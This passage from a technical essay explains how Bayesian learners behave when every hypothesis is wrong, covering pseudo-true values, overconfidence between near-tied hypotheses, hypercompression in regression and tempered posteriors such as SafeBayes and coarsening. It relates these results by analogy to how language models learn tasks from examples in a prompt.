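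Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give an example of why some extra condition is necessary. The true process produces numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reference hypothesis spreads its probability evenly between 0 and 2. The learner's candidates put almost half their probability between 0 and 1 and the rest between 1 and 1.5. Their KL divergences from the truth get arbitrarily close to that of the reference hypothesis, but the candidates never become similar to it, because they distribute the rest of their probability differently over numbers that never appear in the data. Two hypotheses can therefore have almost equal KL divergence from the truth and still disagree strongly about cases that don't occur in the evidence.

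For many standard models, the conditions for belief to settle on the nearest hypothesis are mild. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, showed this for exponential models, which include models of coin flips. But belief need not settle if several hypotheses tie for nearest, and Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found that it can fail to settle in ordinary regression even without a tie.

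### Nearest on the inputs shown

Most tasks that people give a language model have inputs, unlike the coin. For these tasks, the divergence is an average over inputs, weighted by how often each occurs in the evidence. An input that never appears has no weight, so the nearest hypothesis is nearest only for the inputs shown.

Suppose a user wants a learner to square numbers, y = x², but the learner allows only straight lines with random scatter of a fixed size around them. Grünwald and van Ommen explain that the line with the smallest divergence is then also the line with the smallest average squared error. The table shows this line for examples spread evenly over different ranges, along with its prediction for x = 3, where the user wants 9. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error on the example inputs.

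| Inputs shown | Nearest line | Typical error on those inputs | Prediction at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | y = x − 0.17 | 0.07 | 2.83 |
| 1 to 2 | y = 3x − 2.17 | 0.07 | 6.83 |
| 0 to 2 | y = 2x − 0.67 | 0.30 | 5.33 |
| 2 to 4 | y = 6x − 8.67 | 0.30 | 9.33 |

The first two lines fit their examples equally well, but their predictions at x = 3 differ by 4, and both are far too low. More examples from the same range only make the learner more certain of the same line. Examples from around x = 3 bring the prediction close to 9, but the resulting line fits its examples less closely than the first two fit theirs. How well a model reproduces the examples in a prompt is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle other inputs.

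A learner that also allowed quadratic curves would settle on y = x² from any of these ranges. In a well-specified learner, the choice of inputs affects whether and how quickly the evidence can identify the intended task, but it can't make a wrong task fit better than the intended one in the long run. The choice of inputs can, however, determine which wrong task a misspecified learner settles on.

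Ramamoorthi and colleagues extend the concentration theorem to inputs that an experimenter chooses, which is closer to how people write prompts. Their extension also assumes that the inputs keep returning to every region of interest and that the same hypothesis is nearest to the truth at each individual input. Straight lines can't meet the second assumption when the truth is a curve, because a line that matches the curve at some inputs misses it at others.

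In the card game, this can make a sensible choice of examples harmful. Suppose the family adds up the values of the cards and doubles the total if the hand contains a pair. The learner considers only two tasks, "add up the values" and "add up the values and double them", and starts from even odds. As in the earlier example with capitals and largest cities, each task gives its own answer a probability of 0.95 and the other task's answer a probability of 0.01.

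Every hand then multiplies the odds by 95 in favour of one task or the other. If three of ten scored hands contain a pair, seven hands favour plain adding and three favour doubling, so the odds for plain adding are 95⁴ to 1, or about 81 million to 1. If the family instead shows seven hands with a pair, to make the unusual part of the rule clear, the odds are about 81 million to 1 for doubling, and the learner doubles the score of every hand, including those without a pair.

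Every example in both prompts is correct, and the second prompt focuses more on the part of the rule that needs explaining. If the learner had the family's rule among its hypotheses, it could easily identify the rule from either prompt. The usual advice to include examples of unusual cases therefore assumes that the model can infer a rule that covers both usual and unusual cases.

### Nearest in log loss

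Even on the inputs shown, "nearest" is measured by log loss, which penalises confident mistakes very heavily and so may rank hypotheses differently from how the user would.

Suppose a company wants to sort expenses into its own categories, and the learner has two candidate rules, both wrong. The first rule gives the company's category a probability of 0.999 for nine expenses in ten and 0.0001 for the rest. The second rule gives the company's category 0.45 and one wrong category 0.55 for every expense. The first rule's average log loss is 0.92 nats per expense and the second's is 0.80, so belief moves to the second. If the learner then answers with the most probable category, it is wrong on every expense, whereas the first rule would have been right on 90% of them.

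The numbers are extreme, but the conflict is general. Bayes' rule can favour a hypothesis that is always uncertain over one that is usually right and occasionally very wrong, even when a user who counts right answers would prefer the latter. Belief moves to the first rule if its mistakes are less confident. For example, giving the company's category a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.0001 on the difficult expenses lowers the rule's average loss to 0.46 nats, which is enough to reverse the order.

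### Whether pseudo-true values should guide decisions

Economists often work with models they know are simplified, so they have long had to ask what a pseudo-true value is useful for. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) points out that this value is the real target of fitting a wrong model. Relying on it can be dangerous if the analyst wanted to know something else.

Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, study a decision-maker who suspects the model is wrong. They assume the decision-maker knows the distribution of the data exactly, as if after infinitely many observations. The quantity of interest is still unknown, because the model's equations may not hold at its true value. The decision-maker therefore has a prior over both the quantity and the size and direction of the model's error.

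This differs from the learner with two coins, which never doubts that one of them is real. That learner settles on 70% because it is the best option in its hypothesis space. Andrews and colleagues ask whether someone who admits that all their hypotheses may be false should also come to believe the pseudo-true value.

They find that belief concentrates on the pseudo-true value only under special priors. In the linear models they study, this happens if the prior treats the model's error as vanishingly small and gives very little probability to errors much larger than expected. Belief still concentrates there even when the model clearly doesn't fit the data. They object that few economists could defend such a prior.

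The convergence is also fragile. Belief no longer concentrates if the data reveal any misfit and the decision-maker gives a fixed weight, however small, to a second prior that allows errors of every size. The misfit is far more probable under the second prior than under the assumption of tiny errors, so the second prior dominates the posterior, and belief stays spread out even though the decision-maker knows the data distribution perfectly. Concentration also fails for some priors with heavier tails, which make large errors more probable. People with different priors about the model's error then reach different conclusions from the same data, and more data cannot resolve the disagreement.

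This happens because a model's error has one part that shows up as misfit in the data but doesn't move the pseudo-true value away from the truth, and another that moves the pseudo-true value but doesn't show in the fit. For the line fitted to squares between 0 and 1, the typical error of 0.07 is visible in the data, but the error of 6.17 at x = 3 is not. In one of the paper's examples, the model likewise describes how an outcome depends on an input, and the decision-maker wants to know the outcome at inputs that the data don't contain.

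Andrews and colleagues therefore propose an interval that is centred on the pseudo-true value and widens as the visible misfit grows. It contains the true value with the stated probability, on average over the prior, if the model's error is equally likely to point in any direction. They put no limit on the size of the error.

The guarantee depends heavily on that assumption about direction. With five evenly spaced inputs from 0 to 1, equally weighted, their formula gives a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 4.2 for the value at x = 3, far below the intended 9. The guarantee holds on average over many possible errors, and a curve that bends steadily away from the line is an unfavourable case. Visible misfit is a useful warning that the intended task may be missing, but it can badly understate the error on new inputs.

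Pseudo-true values can still be the right basis for a decision. If belief concentrates on the pseudo-true value, and losses are bounded and change smoothly, the best action approaches the one that would be best if that value were true. In another of the paper's examples, a government wants to set a subsidy equal to a treatment's average effect, and its loss is the square of the amount by which it misses. If its prior for the model's error is symmetric and its prior for the effect favours no particular effect size, the best subsidy equals the pseudo-true value, even though the government remains uncertain.

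In the coin example, whether the learner's mistake does harm depends on the decision. Someone who has to call heads or tails will call heads whether they believe the chance of heads is 60% or 70%, so the mistake does no harm. But suppose a bet on heads costs 65 cents and pays a dollar. Someone who believes 70% will accept the bet, lose 5 cents a time on average, and keep accepting it however many more flips they see.

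### When the nearest hypothesis is the best available

For some losses, the nearest hypothesis is also the best one the learner has. Grünwald and van Ommen discuss linear regression, where, if the size of the scatter is fixed, the nearest line has the smallest squared error of any line in the hypothesis space. If the learner estimates the scatter too, the nearest hypothesis also gives the correct value for its own average squared error. A user who judges answers by squared error, and whose future inputs resemble the examples, can't do better with any other line in the space.

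Sometimes the nearest hypothesis is exactly right about the part that matters. Kleijn and van der Vaart consider a learner that assumes normally distributed errors around an unknown curve when the real errors have some other distribution. Under their conditions, the learner still finds the correct curve if that curve is in the prior's support. Ramamoorthi and colleagues obtain a similar result for quantiles, so a learner with the wrong error distribution can still converge on, for example, the correct median at each input.

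The same can happen with prompts. In the example with capitals and largest cities, the learner assumed that demonstrations show the right answer 95% of the time. Suppose the user is more careless, and where the two tasks disagree, 80% of the demonstrations give the largest city, 10% give the capital by mistake and 10% give some other wrong answer that is equally probable under both tasks. The learner is then misspecified, because neither of its hypotheses matches these rates. Even so, each demonstration where the tasks disagree adds an average of (0.8 − 0.1) × ln 95, or about 3.2 nats, in favour of "largest city". Belief converges on the intended task, and the learner is wrong only about how often the user makes mistakes.

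In the card game, the missing part is the scoring rule, so the nearest hypothesis must get some hands wrong. How much this matters depends on the hands the family will want scored. If only 2% of them contain a pair, and pairs are about as rare in the prompt, the learner settles on plain adding and scores 98% of hands correctly. If the family instead fills the prompt with pairs, the learner settles on doubling and scores only 2% of the same hands correctly.

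## When several wrong hypotheses compete

Belief reliably settles on the nearest hypothesis only if one hypothesis is strictly nearest and the accumulating evidence increasingly favours it over its rivals. But two wrong hypotheses can be equally or almost equally near. A very large hypothesis space can also contain, at every stage, bad hypotheses that happen to fit the evidence so far. The results below concern ideal Bayesian learners and apply only by analogy to language models when someone keeps adding examples to a prompt.

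### A fair coin and two biased hypotheses

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, consider a learner that allows only two coins, one that lands heads 40% of the time and one that lands heads 60% of the time. It starts from even odds. The real coin is fair, so both hypotheses are wrong by the same amount. Each head multiplies the odds for the 60% coin by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so

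log odds for the 60% coin = (number of heads − number of tails) × ln 1.5

The log odds follow a random walk in which each flip moves them up or down by 0.405 nats with equal probability. They have no tendency to drift in either direction, but they don't stay near zero, because the gap between heads and tails is typically about √n after n flips. A gap of 12 pushes the posterior past 99%, however many flips there have been.

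| Flips | Typical gap between heads and tails | Typical size of the log odds (nats) | Chance that the posterior is between 1% and 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 13 | 0.272 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 41 | 0.088 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 128 | 0.028 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 405 | 0.009 |

Suppose a million flips give 500,500 heads (50.05%). The learner's odds for the 60% coin over the 40% coin are then about 10^176 to 1. With 499,500 heads, the odds would favour the 40% coin by the same amount. In the long run, the learner assigns near-certainty to the 60% coin in half of all datasets and to the 40% coin in the other half, although the data contain no information in favour of either.

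As with the earlier pair of coins, evidence also makes a perfect prediction worse, moving it from 50% heads at even odds to 40% or 60%. But in a similar example with coins that land heads 20% and 80% of the time, Grünwald and van Ommen point out that the walk keeps crossing zero, roughly √n times in n flips, so a learner that was sure of one coin can later become sure of the other.

The family's card game, in which only hands with a pair count double, can produce the same tie between never doubling and always doubling. If half of all hands contain a pair and the family pastes in random hands, each hand shifts the odds between these two rules by a factor of 95, and is equally likely to favour either one. Ten hands split evenly only 25% of the time. Otherwise, the odds favour one of the two wrong rules by at least 9,000 to 1. By analogy, two people who want the same thing and give equally good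 examples could get opposite behaviour from a model, and further examples would make the model more confident in each case but still wrong.

Yang and Zhu show that the same thing can happen when the competing models have parameters to fit, provided that the best-fitting versions of the two models make different predictions. If those versions make the same predictions, the posterior varies from dataset to dataset but doesn't go to 0 or 1, however much data there is. This happens, for example, when one model says that a weighing scale reads too low by some unknown amount and the other says that it reads too high, but the scale is accurate.

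### Overconfident before reliable

Exact ties are rare, but near-ties also cause problems. Yang and Zhu replace the 40% coin with a 42% coin. The new coin is slightly less wrong than the 60% coin, so the learner's belief must eventually settle on it. The table shows how often the learner is more than 99% sure of each coin.

| Flips | Sure of the 42% coin | Sure of the 60% coin | Sure of neither |
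|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6% | 6.7% | 79.8% |
| 1,000 | 58.8% | 14.8% | 26.4% |
| 10,000 | 97.2% | 1.5% | 1.3% |

Increasing the number of flips from 100 to 1,000 more than doubles the chance that a learner becomes nearly certain of the worse coin. At 1,000 flips, about one in five of the learners that are more than 99% sure are sure of the worse coin. For every sample size from 36 to 11,611 flips, the worse coin gets more than 99% support in more than 1% of datasets. Yang and Zhu conclude that the method can become overconfident before it becomes reliable.

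This happens because each flip moves the log odds by about 0.36 nats in one direction or the other, but the average drift towards the 42% coin is 0.0074 nats per flip. After 1,000 flips, the drift adds up to 7.4 nats, still less than the typical random variation of 11.5 nats.

If the learner instead chooses between a 40% coin and a 42% coin, the drift is the same, because 40% and 60% are equally far from the truth. But the two coins now make similar predictions, so one flip moves the log odds by only about 0.04 nats. After 1,000 flips, the random part is typically 1.3 nats, and the learner almost always favours the 42% coin. Strong support for the worse hypothesis therefore arises when the two hypotheses are wrong in opposite directions.

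*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich, Ding and colleagues, 2020) derives a similar result for linear regression. The log odds between two models vary more from dataset to dataset if the models approximate the truth in very different ways, if each has flexibility that the other lacks, or if both underestimate the noise. Oelrich and colleagues also found overconfidence in published research. In one economics paper, one of nine versions of a model of the economy had a posterior probability of 99%. When they resampled the data 1,000 times, some version exceeded 99% in 35% of the new datasets, but five different versions did so across those datasets.

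The analogous case in prompting is two plausible misreadings that err in opposite ways, such as a summary style that is too brief and one that is too detailed. Adding examples may make the model consistently follow one misreading long before it becomes likely to follow the better one. Trying a different set of examples of the same kind, as Oelrich and colleagues did by resampling, would be a better test than repeating the prompt with the same ones.

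### A lucky rule for every amount of data

When two hypotheses are nearly tied, the worse one can win only by chance, and with enough data it will eventually lose. But a learner with infinitely many bad hypotheses may always have one that has fit the data well by chance so far. Grünwald and Langford proved in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* that this can keep a Bayesian learner from ever finding the best hypothesis.

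Their learner labels examples as 0 or 1. It has an infinite list of classifiers, which are rules that give every input a label. In one instance of their theorem, a single good classifier is wrong on 20% of examples, and each of the others is wrong on 35%. These bad classifiers label every easy example correctly. On the hard examples, which are 70% of the total, each bad classifier is right half the time, independently of the others.

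The proof compares the good classifier with the luckiest bad one. Out of m examples, about 0.7m are hard. Any given bad classifier gets all of these right with a probability of about 1 in 2^(0.7m), so one of the first 2^(0.7m) or so probably has a perfect record. The theorem assumes a prior that falls slowly along the list of classifiers, to roughly 1/k at position k. The lucky classifier therefore loses about 0.7 bits per example to its low prior, but almost nothing to the data.

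The good classifier can have a high prior, but its mistakes raise its log loss. Even if the learner knows that this classifier is right 80% of the time, its log loss is 0.72 bits per example, the same as for a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. The lucky classifier's loss is only 0.7, so with enough data it has a higher posterior probability than the good one, and the ratio between the two grows exponentially.

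Further examples reveal the lucky classifier's errors, but by then another classifier further down the list has made none. The learner keeps replacing one bad classifier with another, and its error rate stays near 35%. A learner that lets all its classifiers vote, weighted by their posterior probabilities, does no better in the long run. Across the cases the theorem covers, the gap between the learner's error rate and the best available one can approach 16 percentage points.

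The learner fails because it assumes that each classifier's chance of being wrong is the same on every input, which is false here. This happens whatever prior probability below one the good classifier starts with. If the assumption were true of the good classifier, belief would converge on it. The data also contain enough information to find the good classifier, and Grünwald and Langford give a simple rule that does so by choosing the classifier with the fewest mistakes after a penalty for a low prior.

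The possible gap shrinks if the prior falls faster along the list, and it disappears if the list is finite. A language model is finite, so the analogy suggests at most a long delay before it reaches the intended behaviour. As a user adds examples, the model might replace one coincidental pattern with a more elaborate one that fits every example so far, when a simpler rule with a few exceptions would have served the user better.

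### Easy examples that spoil a regression

Grünwald and Langford's problem is artificial, so Grünwald and van Ommen looked for the same failure in linear regression, one of the most common tools in statistics. Their learner predicts a number from up to 50 input variables. Each hypothesis multiplies some of these variables by coefficients, adds up the results, and assumes that the random scatter around this sum is the same size whatever the inputs. The learner must estimate how many variables to use, their coefficients and the size of the scatter. Its priors for all three are standard and favour fewer variables.

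To generate each data point, the experimenters flipped a fair coin. On heads, the point was an easy one, with all the inputs and the output exactly zero. On tails, the inputs were random, and the output was 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise with a variance of 1/20.

The nearest hypothesis uses those four variables with the right coefficients and a variance of 1/40, which is the average over the two kinds of points. It is wrong only in that its variance is the same at every point.

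A control experiment had no easy points and a constant variance of 1/40, so the learner was well-specified. Standard Bayesian inference then predicted accurately, selected the right number of variables and estimated its own accuracy correctly.

With the easy points, the learner failed on all three. As more data arrived, the posterior moved to hypotheses with more and more variables. Up to about 100 data points, the learner's average squared error was about three times that of the nearest hypothesis, and its predictions were overconfident.

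It did recover at much larger sample sizes. But when Grünwald and van Ommen allowed 100 variables instead of 50, recovery took much more data. In the control experiment, the extra variables made almost no difference. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that a learner with unlimited variables would never recover, but they don't prove it.

In a second version, there is one input between −1 and 1, the output is zero on average at every input, and the learner can choose polynomial curves of degree up to 50. Again, about half the points lie exactly at the origin, and the rest are noisy. After 100 points, the learner's curve passed through the origin but swung well away from zero elsewhere. A learner that saw only the noisy points performed very well. Adding the points at the origin made the predictions much worse, even though those points lie exactly on the correct curve.

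The closest analogy in prompting is adding trivial cases, such as blank fields that should stay blank. A model that assumed the user was equally precise in every example might infer from these cases that the examples contain almost no noise, and then treat accidental details of the harder ones as part of the task.

### Why a mixture of bad hypotheses can win

This failure seems to conflict with the earlier result that, given a suitable prior, a misspecified learner's total log loss can't be much higher than that of the nearest hypothesis. In linear regression, any single hypothesis with a log loss close to the minimum also has a squared error close to the minimum, yet the learner's squared error was about three times too large.

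This happens because the learner predicts with a mixture of hypotheses, which can have a lower log loss than any of its members, as the mixture of two coins did at odds of 4 to 1. In the regression experiment, each hypothesis predicts the same scatter everywhere, but the mixture's predictions can be tightly concentrated at the easy points and more spread out elsewhere.

The invented example below uses round numbers to show how this affects the two kinds of loss. Both predictors have the right average prediction at the easy points, but the mixture's average prediction is poor at the noisy points.

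| | Nearest hypothesis | Mixture of bad hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Variance it assumes at easy points | 1/40 | 1/400 |
| Variance it assumes at noisy points | 1/40 | 1/10 |
| Actual squared error at easy points | 0 | 0 |
| Actual squared error at noisy points | 1/20 | 1/10 |
| Average squared error | 1/40 | 1/20 |
| Average log loss (nats) | −0.43 | −0.90 |

(Log loss can be negative here because the predictions are probability densities, which can exceed one.)

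The mixture's average squared error is twice as large, but its log loss is lower by 0.48 nats per point. Its greater confidence at the easy points lowers its log loss by 1.15 nats at each one, while its log loss is only 0.19 nats higher at each noisy point. That confidence doesn't reduce squared error, because both predictors already have the right answer at the easy points.

Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because a lower log loss means a shorter file in data compression, and the learner compresses the data better than its best single hypothesis can. In one run of the experiment, the learner's lead over that hypothesis in total log loss had passed 30 nats after about 90 points. If the model and prior were right, the probability of a lead of K nats over the true hypothesis would be at most e^(−K), which is less than one in ten trillion for 30 nats. Such a lead is therefore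 strong evidence that something in the model or the prior is wrong.

Hypercompression also explains why the posterior doesn't move to the nearest hypothesis. Under Bayes' rule, a group of hypotheses gains weight according to how well its members predict together, and here a group of bad ones predicts the sequence better than the best one alone. In the *Supplementary material* to their paper, Grünwald and van Ommen argue that for independent data, belief can fail to concentrate around the nearest hypothesis in only two ways. Either the prior gives too little weight to that hypothesis's neighbourhood, or the learner's mixture predicts at least as well as the nearest hypothesis while most of its members predict much worse.

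The learner's behaviour is fine for someone who only wants low log loss, but a user usually wants something else. By analogy, a model could get better at predicting the next demonstration in a prompt, mainly by becoming more confident about the demonstration's easy parts, while its answers to the difficult cases get worse.

### How far these failures extend

Grünwald and van Ommen call their regression data "evilly chosen", and some changes weaken the effect. It is smaller if the easy points have a little scatter. One alternative prior works well when half the points are easy, but fails badly when somewhat more of them are. Fixing the scatter at a value well above that of the nearest hypothesis avoids the problem, because the learner can no longer become overconfident at the easy points. Other standard methods for choosing the number of variables, including several forms of cross-validation,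 also had severe problems with these data, so the difficulty isn't limited to Bayesian inference. Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to give the likelihood less weight.

Grünwald and van Ommen cite preliminary work by Rianne de Heide, who found similar overfitting in two real-world datasets, one of daily maximum temperatures at Seattle airport and one of air pollution measurements from London. In both datasets, the scatter seems to vary with the inputs.

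Hypercompression can't persist if the hypothesis space is convex, that is, if every mixture of hypotheses is itself one of the hypotheses. No mixture can then have a lower expected log loss than the nearest hypothesis. For the fair coin, allowing every bias from 40% to 60%, including the true 50%, is enough.

Filling the gaps between hypotheses is not always enough. In the regression experiment, the coefficients could already take any value, but the hypothesis space was still not convex, because each hypothesis predicts a single bell curve for the output and a mixture of two bell curves can have two peaks. A convex space would have to include mixtures of any number of bell curves, which Grünwald and van Ommen consider impractical. More generally, Fuchs (2026) argues in *Model Specification and Efficient Truth Convergence* that belief converges on the best member of a convex space, but that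 such spaces are often huge and may need a lot of data before they give informative answers.

Even then, the hypothesis with the lowest log loss may not be the best one for the task. Grünwald and Langford considered adding all the mixtures to their classification problem. Belief would converge on the distribution nearest the true one, but that distribution can make more labelling mistakes than the best classifier in the original list.

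## Giving the evidence less weight with tempered posteriors

To repair their regression learner, Grünwald and van Ommen raise the likelihood to a power before multiplying it by the prior. The power is the learning rate, η (eta), and the result is a tempered posterior:

tempered posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

For two hypotheses A and B, this multiplies the evidence by η and leaves the prior alone:

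log posterior odds = log prior odds + η × Σ log [P(observation | A) / P(observation | B)]

At η = 1, this is ordinary Bayes. At η = 0, the evidence has no effect and the posterior always equals the prior. At η = 0.5, a learner needs two demonstrations to learn what an ordinary Bayesian learns from one. (The step size in neural network training is also called a learning rate, but it is unrelated.)

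Sometimes a lower η is the right correction. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, consider a learner that estimates the average of some measurements but assumes the wrong variance. If it assumes a variance of 1 and the real variance is 4, it treats each measurement as four times as informative as it is. Setting η = 1/4 removes this error completely.

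### Why less weight helps against many wrong hypotheses

The regression learner failed because a large group of bad hypotheses together kept too much weight. The earlier coin example shows how tempering can prevent this. In that example, the learner allows only coins that land heads 20% or 70% of the time, but the real coin lands heads 60% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds for the 20% coin against the 70% coin by 0.29, and each tail multiplies them by 2.67. These odds shrink in a typical record, but their average over all possible records grows by a factor of 0.6 × 0.29 + 0.4 × 2.67 ≈ 1.24 per flip, because a few rare records with very many tails give the 20% coin enormous odds.

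Such records are too rare to matter when there is only one bad hypothesis, but among a huge number of them, each wrong in its own way, some will probably have been lucky at any given moment. At η = 0.5, a head multiplies the odds by 0.53 and a tail by 1.63, so the average factor falls to 0.97. For any η below about 0.59, the average odds shrink with every flip. If the average odds of every bad hypothesis in a space shrink by at least some fixed margin with each flip, their combined odds also shrink on average, however many there are.

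Wu and Martin give Grünwald and van Ommen's version of this argument. When η is small enough, the tempered posterior is the same as the ordinary posterior of a different model that does contain the true process. But how small η must be depends on the true process, so the learner has to choose η from the data.

### How SafeBayes chooses the learning rate

Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, scores each candidate η by how well it would have predicted the data in the order they arrived:

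1. Choose a list of candidates. In the main experiments, they ran from 1 down to 1/256 in steps of about 20%.
2. For one candidate, compute the tempered posterior from the data points before the next one.
3. Compute the log loss of each hypothesis on the next point, and average these losses using the posterior probabilities as weights.
4. Repeat this for every data point and add up the results.
5. Do the same for the other candidates and choose the η with the lowest total.

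Step 3 differs from the usual Bayesian score, which averages the hypotheses' predictions and then computes the log loss of that average. At odds of 4 to 1 for the 70% coin, the averaged prediction is exactly right and has no extra loss. SafeBayes instead averages the two coins' extra losses, which are 0.023 and 0.382 nats, so its score is 0.8 × 0.023 + 0.2 × 0.382 = 0.094 nats. The two scores agree only when the posterior has concentrated on hypotheses that make the same predictions.

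Grünwald and van Ommen first considered choosing η by the usual score, but this tends to give an η near 1 and doesn't improve predictions, because the mixtures that caused the problem score well.

SafeBayes largely repaired the regression. It needed about twice as many data points as in the control experiment to reach the same accuracy, which is reasonable when half the points carry little information. Allowing 100 variables instead of 50 made hardly any difference. With polynomial curves, SafeBayes set η to about 0.4 after 100 points, and its curve predicted very well. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes.

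In another experiment, the learner always used all 50 variables, and SafeBayes did better than ordinary Bayes even with a correct model. Grünwald and van Ommen traced this to the prior, under which coefficients would typically be much larger than the real ones. When they drew the coefficients from the prior instead, ordinary Bayes was at least as good, though the difference was small.

SafeBayes is designed to find the nearest hypothesis, which isn't always what a user wants. In the coin example, the score falls as belief moves to the 70% coin, so SafeBayes would tend to keep η at 1 and predict 70% heads rather than preserve the mixture that predicts 60%.

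### Other goals lead to other learning rates

Wu and Martin compared SafeBayes with three other methods. Holmes and Walker's method matches the learner's expected information gain to what ordinary Bayes would gain if the model were correct. Lyddon and colleagues match the spread of the posterior to the spread of estimates from randomly reweighted data. Syring and Martin resample the data repeatedly and adjust η until the learner's 95% regions contain the original estimate 95% of the time.

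The comparison measured how often a region that should contain the true values 95% of the time actually did. The table shows results for a linear regression in which the noise was up to 100 times as large for some inputs as for others, although the learner assumed constant noise.

| Method | η, 100 points | Coverage, 100 points | η, 400 points | Coverage, 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syring and Martin | 0.54 | 98% | 0.53 | 95% |
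| SafeBayes | 0.75 | 87% | 0.78 | 84% |
| Holmes and Walker | 0.94 | 80% | 0.89 | 81% |
| Lyddon and colleagues | 2.45 | 38% | 1.25 | 69% |

On the same data, one method more than doubled the weight of the evidence and another almost halved it. The method designed for coverage did best on coverage. The average error of the estimates was the same for all four methods, because η mainly changed how certain the learner was.

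None of the four methods worked when the model was more seriously wrong. Wu and Martin used a logistic regression of the wrong shape to estimate how much a diagnostic measure must improve before patients are more likely than not to report a benefit. In the worst case, coverage was about 75% for all four methods with 100 patients and fell to between 23% and 29% with 400, because the extra data narrowed the posterior around a wrong value.

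They then replaced the likelihood with a count of how many patients a threshold misclassifies. With 400 patients, Syring and Martin's method reached 96% coverage, and the estimates became more accurate. The improvement came from changing how the learner measured fit, which no choice of η could do.

Most newer methods get the spread right with less computation. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (Onizuka, 2026) derives a formula for η that needs no repeated fitting. The method in *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching* (Tanaka, 2026) needs two fits of the posterior, where Syring and Martin's typically needed between 1,000 and 10,000. Tanaka also points out that the right η can differ between quantities in the same model.

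Another recent proposal is to choose η by checking whether data simulated from the tempered posterior resemble the real data. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that this fails for a standard type of linear model. If the noise variance is known, the check gives the same result for every η. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) notes that existing methods reflect different goals, so there may be no single best η.

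### What a fixed learning rate leaves unchanged

If there are finitely many hypotheses and one is strictly nearest, a learner with any fixed η above zero settles on the same hypothesis as an ordinary Bayesian, because tempering only multiplies the average evidence per observation by η. In the coin example, a learner with η = 0.1 needs 200 typical flips to become as sure of the 70% coin as an ordinary Bayesian is after 20.

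Tempering also can't add a hypothesis. If the rule of the family's card game has a prior of zero, its posterior is zero at every η. Tempering only makes the learner move more slowly towards the same wrong rule. *Priors Matter* (2025) cites a related proof that tempering does not affect how well a learner predicts under several conditions, including a large sample.

If two hypotheses start at even odds, η doesn't change which of them is more probable after the data, but it does reduce overconfidence. In the earlier example with a fair coin and hypotheses of 42% and 60% heads, an ordinary Bayesian was more than 99% sure of the worse hypothesis in 14.8% of datasets after 1,000 flips. With η = 1/4, this falls to about 1%. However, the learner is also that sure of the better one in only 16% of datasets, down from 58.8%.

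Exact ties remain a problem. With a fair coin and hypotheses of 40% and 60% heads, setting η to 0.1 makes the log odds ten times smaller, but they still tend to move further from zero as data accumulate. After 100,000 flips, the posterior probability of each hypothesis is between 1% and 99% in 28% of datasets, compared with 3% for ordinary Bayes. Both shares approach zero as the number of flips grows.

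### Limiting the total evidence

A learner that never becomes certain needs an η that falls as the data grow. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, derive one from the idea that the data are slightly corrupted. Their learner assumes that its model produced some ideal data and that the observed data are close to them, as measured by KL divergence. It doesn't know how close, so it puts a prior on the divergence with an average of 1/c. The resulting coarsened posterior is approximately a tempered posterior with

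η = 1 / (1 + n/c)

where n is the number of observations. Together, the observations then count as nc/(n + c) full ones, which is always less than c. While n is much smaller than c, the learner behaves almost like an ordinary Bayesian.

Miller and Dunson's simplest example tests whether a coin is fair or has some unknown bias. They set c to 1,250 to tolerate a shift of about two percentage points. Suppose 51% of 100,000 flips are heads. With even prior odds, the ordinary posterior probability that the coin is fair is about one in two million, while the coarsened posterior probability is 96%. If 56% are heads, the coarsened probability is also low, at 0.4%.

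The same method can stop a learner from adding structure to explain small mismatches between its model and the data. In another example, the data came from two slightly skewed groups, but the model allowed only symmetrical ones. Ordinary Bayes kept adding groups as the data grew, while the coarsened posterior settled on two.

If the learner starts from even odds between the coins with 20% and 70% heads, a limit of c flips keeps the log odds for the 70% coin near 0.359c. The table shows the prediction after a very large number of flips.

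| Limit c, in flips | Odds for the 70% coin | Prediction for heads | Extra loss per flip (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 to 1 | 49.4% | 0.022 |
| 2 | 2.1 to 1 | 53.6% | 0.008 |
| 3.9 | 4 to 1 | 60.0% | 0 |
| 10 | 36 to 1 | 68.7% | 0.017 |
| No limit | Grow without end | 70.0% | 0.023 |

A limit of about 3.9 flips gives perfect predictions, even though neither hypothesis is true. But calculating that limit requires already knowing that the real coin lands heads 60% of the time. The best limit would be about 3.0 if the coin landed heads 50% of the time, and about 7 if it landed heads 69% of the time. It also depends on the prior, and is zero for a learner that starts at 4 to 1.

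Miller and Dunson's method wouldn't give this value, because it has a different purpose. The 70% coin diverges from the real one by 0.023 nats, so a learner that expected a corruption of that size would set c to about 44. Its odds would reach roughly 8 million to 1 in favour of that coin, and it would predict 70%.

A limit on the total weight of the evidence can also prevent a model from ever overcoming a poor prior. Suppose the intended task starts at odds of 1 to 1,000, each demonstration is worth 0.5 nats, and the total is capped at ten full demonstrations. The evidence then adds at most 5 nats, so the odds never rise above about 1 to 7, however many demonstrations the user supplies. An ordinary Bayesian would reach even odds after 14 demonstrations, and one with a fixed η of 0.5 would reach them after 28.

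### Cold posteriors in neural networks

Some learners do better if they give the evidence more weight. A Bayesian neural network keeps a posterior over its parameters instead of using one set of values. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) raises this posterior to the power 1/T, where T is a temperature. Setting T = 0.1 counts every data point ten times. Unlike the tempered posteriors above, it also sharpens the prior.

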